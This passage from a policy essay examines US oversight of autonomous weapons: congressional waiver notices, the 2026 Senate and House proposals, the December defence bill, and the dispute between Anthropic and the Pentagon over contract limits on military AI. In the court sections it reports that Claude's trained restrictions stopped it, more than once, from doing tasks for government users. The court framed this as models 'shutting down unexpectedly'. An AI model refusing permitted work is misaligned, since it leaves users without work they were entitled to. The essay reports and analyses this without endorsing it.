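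Requiring an unclassified notice is valuable because members of Congress can discuss it with outside experts, which they cannot do with a secret briefing. But the notice may come too late to affect a decision. If the deputy secretary had waived the review on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, the department could have waited until 30 March, a month into the war, to tell Congress.

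Another weakness, according to Basumallik and colleagues, is that the department has to give a waiver's expected duration but does not have to send a new notice if the waiver runs longer. A waiver with no end date could last for years after a single notice. They suggest requiring a notice for each extension and regular updates on open-ended waivers.

The Section 1061 notices also cover only formal waivers. Officials can avoid the review without a waiver by deciding that a weapon is exempt, and although they must document why, the notices leave that decision out. If developers restricted the tank-hunting munition to formations that somebody had already selected, it would need no waiver, and Congress might never hear of it.

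### The Senate's rules for machines and the House's rules for commanders

In June 2026 the Senate committee proposed to go beyond reporting requirements and regulate the weapons themselves, partly because of a dispute over the terms on which an AI company would supply the Pentagon. Two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, wrote most of the framework, and the committee's Republican majority agreed to include it in the draft defence bill.

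The committee wanted the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the weapons. Its framework kept the standard of appropriate human judgment and added that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. According to the Arms Control Association, a system would have to let human operators supervise it, give them enough data to do so, and let them step in or stop it. It would also have to include fail-safe mechanisms for returning it to manual control and keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets.

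This would be stricter than the directive, which allows autonomous weapons without supervision if they pass the review. A munition with a video link and an abort button would probably comply while the link worked, but it is less clear whether it would comply under jamming. If the law required only a design that permits supervision in normal conditions, the officer could still launch the tank-hunting munition into a jammed area. If supervision had to be possible throughout the attack, the officer could not do so, and a pilot could not fire Horowitz's missile, which nobody can call back. Whether the United States builds weapons like the Harpy could depend on which requirement applies, so Congress should specify it in the law.

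The requirement for records would help provide better evidence about errors, but only if the records survive the munition's impact. The committee also proposed a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are especially useful because they are more common than accidents. If officers had called off ten dives at harvesters, engineers could correct the target description before a later dive killed someone.

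All this defines "appropriate" more fully than the directive does, but most of the detail still concerns the machine. An officer could supervise a munition, keep perfect records and be able to stop it, but still have drawn the square from an outdated map. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes the draft as essentially banning lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". The ban would therefore depend on "appropriate", the word critics have complained about since 2012.

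The committee would write the existing two rounds of review into law and tell the testing office to check weapons in realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt. These new duties would go to an office that the Pentagon wanted to cut by two thirds. The framework does not directly address waivers, as Basumallik and colleagues point out, so it is uncertain whether the deputy secretary could still grant them.

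The committee was more definite about nuclear weapons. It would prohibit the use of AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate one. Members of both parties had proposed such a ban in 2023. Pentagon policy already keeps a person in the loop, but a later administration could drop that policy without Congress's approval. The committee's ban would still allow AI to help choose nuclear targets, which a separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would prohibit. The difference matters because if software drew up a list of strikes, a president with a few minutes to choose from it might have little practical means of questioning it.

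The House committee left the details to the Pentagon. Its bill would give the department a year to update its policy, including the directive, and would require procedures for identifying the people responsible for "authorizing, supervising, and terminating" each use of force. The bill is more explicit than the directive about software that plans attacks. As quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine, it would require the new policy to cover systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on force, including those that develop targets and match weapons to them. Maven fits that description, so the House approach would cover the kind of attack that destroyed the Minab school. But identifying the commander who approved a target would not require anyone to check whether the target's record is out of date.

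Several senators offered their own bills. Mark Kelly, a former Navy combat pilot, introduced *To establish requirements for human judgment in the use of force* (2026) on 4 June, and the Senate committee took substantial parts of it. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), Kelly's bill would put the 2023 Pentagon policy into law. Four days later, Adam Schiff introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, which covers semi-autonomous weapons as well as autonomous ones. Elissa Slotkin also proposed limits. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked both armed services committees to ensure that members of the armed forces have final decision-making authority over lethal autonomous weapons.

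| Proposal | Test of the human part | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons |
| Senate committee | The same, plus "ultimate human responsibility", supervision and a means of stopping | Autonomous weapons and military AI |
| House committee | Procedures that identify who authorises, supervises and ends the use of force | Autonomous weapons and software that influences decisions on force |
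| Kelly | Human judgment and "ultimate human responsibility" | Autonomous weapons |
| Schiff | Human authority, through design and safety requirements | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Final decision-making authority for service members | Lethal autonomous weapons |

"Final" authority has the same ambiguity that "meaningful human control" had in 2013, though it sounds like the strictest of these tests. The officer has final authority over the use of the tank-hunting munition, since nobody else can launch it, but not over the attack on a particular tank. If a law used the phrase without specifying which decision it meant, the Pentagon could choose the meaning.

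Another bill before the U.S. Congress, S. 4656, defines an autonomous weapon in nearly the same words as the Pentagon's directive. That would spare engineers from working with two definitions, but it would also write into law the directive's uncertainty over targeting programs and scattered tank formations, which officials could then no longer correct by themselves.

### The negotiated bill of December 2026

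All of these ideas depended on a defence bill that was in trouble for other reasons. House Democrats on the armed services committee had praised their version as bipartisan and said it would help the services "innovate and field capabilities faster" while Congress kept its oversight. The Senate committee approved its own draft by 18 votes to 9, according to *SASC Completes Markup of National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. But Lee (2026) reports in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* that the House passed its bill on 22 July by only 216 votes to 212, with most Democrats opposed because of the war with Iran, and that Senate Democrats had blocked their chamber's version the week before for the same reason. House Republicans also planned to attach a disputed bill on voter identification.

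On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a text that negotiators had put together from the House's bill and the Senate committee's draft. The announcement did not include a summary, and it is unclear whether either set of rules on human responsibility survived. The titles on procurement and research in the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) contain neither set, but the rules may appear in later titles, where the previous year's act placed its rules on waivers and AI oversight.

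Some related provisions did survive. Section 113 covers standards for autonomous weapons that shoot down small drones, and section 226 covers autonomy requirements for uncrewed surface vessels. Section 212 covers the testing office's deputy directors and the availability of its annual reports. Section 217 keeps a House Armed Services Committee proposal for a central list of test sites and regional test hubs, to help the services test weapons more efficiently. Better access to test ranges would help developers gather evidence about a munition's errors, but it would not determine how many errors are acceptable.

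None of this was law on 9 December, when Reuters still described the text as a bill in *US-Israel integration measures dropped from defense bill, sources say* (Zengerle, 2026). To become law, it needs the approval of both chambers and either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Until then, Congress's binding rules on autonomous weapons are mainly the reporting duties.

### Is a statute worth the loss of flexibility?

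Supporters of a law point out that the officials who would have to restrain themselves are also under orders to move quickly. In October 2026 the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to use the defence bill to protect safety, ethics and the department's legal obligations. Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor in Tbilisi, told Small Wars Journal that the public and American allies worry about civilian deaths with no clear human decision-maker. A law would also give officers a standard to cite if a superior told them to skip a check.

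The department's recent record supports these worries more than its older one does. When it rewrote the directive in 2023, it kept both rounds of review and tightened several rules, though no statute required it to. Since 2025, its leadership has cut the testing office, called for removing "blockers" to AI adoption and let the deadline for the new directive pass without publishing it. Those decisions make it harder to rely on the department's word alone, though they do not amount to abandoning human judgment.

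The best argument for letting the department set its own rules is that rules on technology go out of date in ways their writers do not expect. In the 2023 rewrite, for example, officials extended the exemption for defensive guns to those on uncrewed ships. If the old wording had been a statute, they would have had to wait for Congress, where a defence bill can stall over a war or a voting law. But in the same rewrite, officials used that freedom to drop a clear safeguard, the rule on drones that lose their radio link, without a vote.

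Basumallik and colleagues suggest a compromise. Congress could write all or part of the directive into law, keep a power to waive it, and have the law expire after a year or two unless members renew it. The short term would make Congress review how the rules were working, but one failed negotiation could end them, leaving only a directive that the Pentagon can rewrite.

Congress has tied the military to one of its own documents before. The Detainee Treatment Act of 2005 limited interrogations of detainees in military custody to the methods in an Army field manual, which the Army could revise and did revise the next year. A decade later Congress extended the limit to other agencies, ordered regular reviews of the manual, and required the government to publish any revision 30 days before it took effect. A similar law would suit autonomous weapons fairly well. Officials could update the technical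 details but could not change the rule in private, and Congress could set a few minimums that officials could not revise, such as the ban on AI decisions to launch nuclear weapons.

The 2005 act also shows the limits of a statute. President George W. Bush signed it but stated that he would interpret it in line with his powers as commander in chief, which many people read as a claim that he could set it aside. A future president could say the same about a rule on autonomous weapons. Courts are reluctant to judge how the military fights. If a munition destroyed a farmer's tractor abroad, the farmer would have little chance of getting a court to decide whether the officer had used enough judgment. Congress would mostly have to enforce the rule itself, through hearings and its control of money. To do that, members would need to know how many weapons had gone through the review, how many had avoided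 it, and what those weapons had hit.

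## May the companies that supply AI set limits on its use in weapons?

A company that builds AI can try to keep it out of weapons, either by refusing to sell to the military or by writing limits into its contracts. In 2026 the Pentagon demanded that its AI suppliers give up such limits. Anthropic refused to drop two of its limits, so the Pentagon tried to shut the company out of defence work. Two courts have since reached opposite results on whether the Pentagon could do this.

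### Google's pledge and its removal

Early in 2018, Google employees learned that their company was helping Project Maven analyse drone video. Google said the software was for non-offensive uses, but about 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to leave the project and promise never to build "warfare technology". About a dozen resigned. In June 2018 Google pledged not to develop AI for weapons, or for other technologies whose "principal purpose" was to injure people, but said it would still work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and search and rescue. It let the Maven contract expire in 2019.

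The pledge covered less than the protesters wanted. Software that finds vehicles in video has many purposes, so Google could have argued that the pledge didn't cover Maven. Google could also withdraw the pledge at will, and did so in February 2025. Two of its executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, justified this by saying that democracies should lead in developing AI, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together. In its new principles, Google promises "appropriate human oversight", a phrase as open to interpretation as the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment". OpenAI had dropped its general ban on "military and warfare" uses a year earlier.

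The protest changed what one company did for about seven years, but the Pentagon still got its software because Maven continued with other contractors, mainly Palantir.

### The contract that Anthropic would not sign

Anthropic sold its AI to the military but barred some uses. American defence and intelligence agencies have used its model, Claude, since 2024, and have had special versions called Claude Gov since March 2025. By January 2026 the terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The terms had always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare", according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The Pentagon accepted both limits when it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

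The dispute began that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

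Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged draft wording by email for three months. On 24 February Amodei met Hegseth. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute in court, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said the department had other vendors who would never hold a veto over it, and he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it did not, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label that shuts a company out of sensitive defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires.

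Anthropic refused the day before the deadline. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, because one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential. The same day, a Pentagon spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the military did not want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to the German broadcaster DW. This would rule out few weapons, since almost all have some human involvement, although it sounds close to what Anthropic was asking for. The department also still would not let a supplier's contract restrict what it could lawfully do.

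On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. He accused it of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Michael wrote to Amodei about their latest draft contract, saying "I think we are very close here", but they did not reach an agreement.

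### Unreliable today, or wrong in principle?

Anthropic gave different reasons for its two limits. Amodei called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values, even where the law permits it. He thought autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", and his main objection was that today's models are too unreliable to power them. He said he had offered to help the department improve their reliability, and that it had not accepted.

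Amodei also had objections unrelated to reliability. The February statement adds that autonomous weapons need proper oversight and guardrails that do not yet exist. In an essay that January, he had called for "bright red lines" on both subjects to prevent AI-enabled totalitarianism. His worry about an army of drones that needs no human soldiers is not about reliability either, since better models would make such an army more dangerous.

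| Party | Claim about reliability | Claim of principle |
|---|---|---|
| Google's protesters, 2018 | Not their main point | A technology company should not build tools of war |
| Anthropic, on autonomous weapons | Today's models make too many mistakes | Governments need checks on forces that can act without soldiers |
| Anthropic, on surveillance | Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended | Mass surveillance is incompatible with democracy |
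| The Pentagon | A model that might refuse a task is itself unreliable | Officials decide which lawful uses to make of what they buy |

In their announcements, Trump and Hegseth argued about who should decide how the military uses Claude, and neither claimed that it was ready to choose targets. Anthropic's stated case on weapons was largely about what Claude can do reliably. A disagreement about reliability is, in principle, easier to resolve than one about authority. The two sides could have agreed to keep Claude out of autonomous weapons until independent trials showed an error rate below a set threshold, though the department might still have objected to a company helping to set it.

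They would also have needed to say what Claude was supposed to do. A large language model would be an odd choice for a small munition that has to recognise tanks, because a narrow vision program is faster and cheaper. It is more likely to be useful at a headquarters, coordinating many drones or assigning targets to them. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a ruling by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, quotes a description of Claude as able to identify a military target, determine that the criteria for attacking it are met, and launch a strike, and each of those steps would need its own test.

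### What OpenAI, Google and others accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. It said it shared Anthropic's concerns about surveillance and autonomous weapons and had protected against both. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called the promised safeguards "safety theater".

OpenAI's published terms allow "all lawful purposes" but rule out using its AI to independently direct autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Google's contract for classified work, as the press described it in April 2026, allows "any lawful government purpose". It also says the AI should not be used for autonomous weapons without "appropriate human oversight and control", but gives Google no right to veto lawful operations. Elon Musk's xAI reportedly accepted all lawful uses. In May the Pentagon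 announced agreements with more companies, including Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Nvidia, for "lawful operational use".

The wording matters if one of these companies' models were to select the target for the tank-hunting munition:

| Company | Reported limit on weapons | Could its AI select the tank? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No lethal autonomous warfare | Probably not |
| OpenAI | None, unless law, regulation or policy requires human control | Probably, if the munition passed senior review |
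| Google | "Appropriate human oversight and control" | Depends on who decides what is appropriate |
| xAI | Lawful use | Yes, if the attack was lawful |

Even Anthropic's limit is open to interpretation. Amodei described fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely", and a Pentagon lawyer could argue that the officer who drew the square and launched the munition was in the loop. The limit also doesn't cover decision-support software. Claude was running inside Maven during the war with Iran, where people approved the targets, and neither of Anthropic's two restrictions would have prevented this use.

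A promise to use AI lawfully rules out many uses, such as attacks on civilians. But American law does not require a person to approve or supervise each attack, and the United States denies that international law does. The promise therefore leaves open how much a person must do, which is the point in dispute. The bills that Congress considered in 2026 could have made the law more specific, but a company signing a contract in February could rely only on existing law.

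OpenAI's clause goes further because it includes department policy, and therefore Directive 3000.09. OpenAI said its contract refers to the policies in force when it was signed, so a later rewrite would not loosen the limit. That is a protection if a court would agree. But the directive's 2023 version calls for appropriate human judgment, and the Pentagon deliberately avoided the word "control". Read strictly, the clause bars only what some other rule already forbids, and hardly any rule forbids an autonomous weapon that has passed its reviews.

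### Who knows the machine, and who answers to voters

Engineers who want limits argue that they know their product best. In an email to Michael in January, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's proposals came from understanding its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that the company was not second-guessing military expertise. Builders do know things that a buyer doesn't, because they chose the training data and have watched the model fail in thousands of tests. The philosophers' tracing condition requires that someone both understand a system and expect to answer for it, which is hard to achieve if the people who understand the system have no say in its use.

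The 
supplier's knowledge also has limits. Anthropic knows how often Claude misreads a picture, but not how a particular drone's camera performs in smoke or what else the crew can check. The department and its contractors test each new Claude model before using it, and they could test it inside a weapon, which Anthropic could not easily do alone. A supplier's expertise gives officials a strong reason to listen to its warnings, but it is less clear that the supplier should have the final word.

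Hegseth said that the department's other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns, but some of those vendors' employees shared them. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief supporting Anthropic by employees of OpenAI and Google, writing in a personal capacity. Former service secretaries also filed a brief supporting Anthropic, so the dispute does not simply set engineers against the military.

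The government's supporters are mainly concerned about democratic authority. Voters can remove a president, but they did not choose Amodei and cannot dismiss him. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical AI keeping control over lawful military uses. If every supplier forbade different missions, officers would have to plan around many sets of private rules that few people had voted for. A company with worse motives than Anthropic's could use the same power to favour one ally over another.

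Amodei conceded part of this, writing that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and offered to help it move to another supplier. In his view, Anthropic was deciding only what to sell, as Google did in 2018. How much declining to sell differs from holding a veto depends on whether the buyer has an alternative. A refusal has little effect on the Pentagon if several companies offer similar models, but it can disrupt operations if planners have built their work around one model, even when the company wants no say in those operations.

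Michael said that in a meeting on 4 December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. Nobody could run a missile defence that way. A flat prohibition would avoid the problem because the weapon could not depend on Claude at all. Allowing exceptions was presumably meant to make Anthropic's terms more flexible, but it gave the department its best example of a private company in the chain of command.

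Congress has not decided how much human control these weapons need, which weakens the argument that elected government, rather than companies, should set the limits. The department wrote its own directive and now decides which uses are "lawful." Anthropic's contract briefly imposed a restriction that Congress had not, but a contract is a poor way to make public policy because either side can end it.

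### What a company can enforce after delivery

A Scientific American article discussed whether a company could maintain its ethical limits once its tools were running inside classified military networks. The evidence in the California case suggests that it mostly cannot.

A company has the most influence before it hands over the model. It can train the model to refuse some requests, or decide not to supply it at all. The commercial version of Claude also has safeguards that detect harmful activity and sometimes block it. On Claude Gov, that monitoring records risk scores but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

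After delivery, Anthropic cannot read the department's prompts, change the model or shut it down. A deployed model stays the same until someone replaces it, and the department and cloud providers test any replacement first. The ban on autonomous warfare was therefore purely contractual, and Anthropic would have had no technical means of detecting or stopping an officer's use of Claude in a weapon.

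Training the model to refuse would not solve the problem either. A model asked whether a picture shows a tank may be unable to tell whether its answer will go to an analyst or straight to a munition. If it refused whenever the answer might contribute to an attack, it would be useless for much of the intelligence work that Anthropic supports.

A supplier that cannot see how customers use its product has few ways, other than asking questions, to learn whether they are keeping to the contract. Michael complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation while talking to another contractor. The department treated this as a sign of hostility, though Amodei told it that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and the company denied that it had meant to signal disapproval. If a supplier did find a breach, it could end the contract, withhold the next model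 or sue, but the old model would keep running and much of the evidence would be secret.

OpenAI tried to keep more control by supplying its models only through the cloud, with its own safety software and security-cleared employees involved. This restricts some weapons, because a munition cut off by jamming cannot use a model in a distant data centre. But a cloud model could still choose targets at headquarters and send them to a thousand drones before they lost contact, and OpenAI would depend on its staff to notice and object.

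### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company had to challenge them in different courts. It filed both cases on 9 March 2026.

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. The law in that case lets the secretary exclude a supplier if "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin held that the law covers covert acts, not open arguments over contract terms. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. Her evidence included Michael's memo, which said the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was "increasingly hostile" in the press.

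The government's account of the danger had also changed during the case. Michael first warned that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation. After Anthropic explained that it lacked the access to do this, the government argued that the company might secretly corrupt a future version. Lin replied that many suppliers could do that with an update, and that nothing suggested Anthropic would. Her ruling blocked that designation, the order to contractors and Trump's government-wide ban.

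In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the second designation, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military supply during a war. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The law behind this designation is broader than the law behind the first, because it covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a system to disrupt its use.

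Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, relied on the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude. These restrictions had stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users more than once, and the dispute over the overseas operation had left the department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes his concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". On free speech, the majority found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting regulation of AI.

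The different laws explain only part of the disagreement, since the judges also weighed similar facts differently. The refusals that Lin discussed happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a public health agency using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem. A refusal during a battle would be much more serious, so the majority's concern is reasonable. But every large AI company trains its models to refuse some requests, so the majority's reasoning could apply to any company the department came to distrust. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) objects that the court relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, even though Congress's own statements about the threats it had in mind point to the opposite conclusion.

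On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November. On that day, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

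Neither court decided whether Claude is reliable enough to select targets, or whether a person must control each attack. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose another supplier if it dislikes Anthropic's terms. The remaining legal question is how much more the Pentagon may do. Under the September ruling, a company that insists on a limit can lose both its own defence contracts and its subcontracts on other companies' work for the Pentagon.
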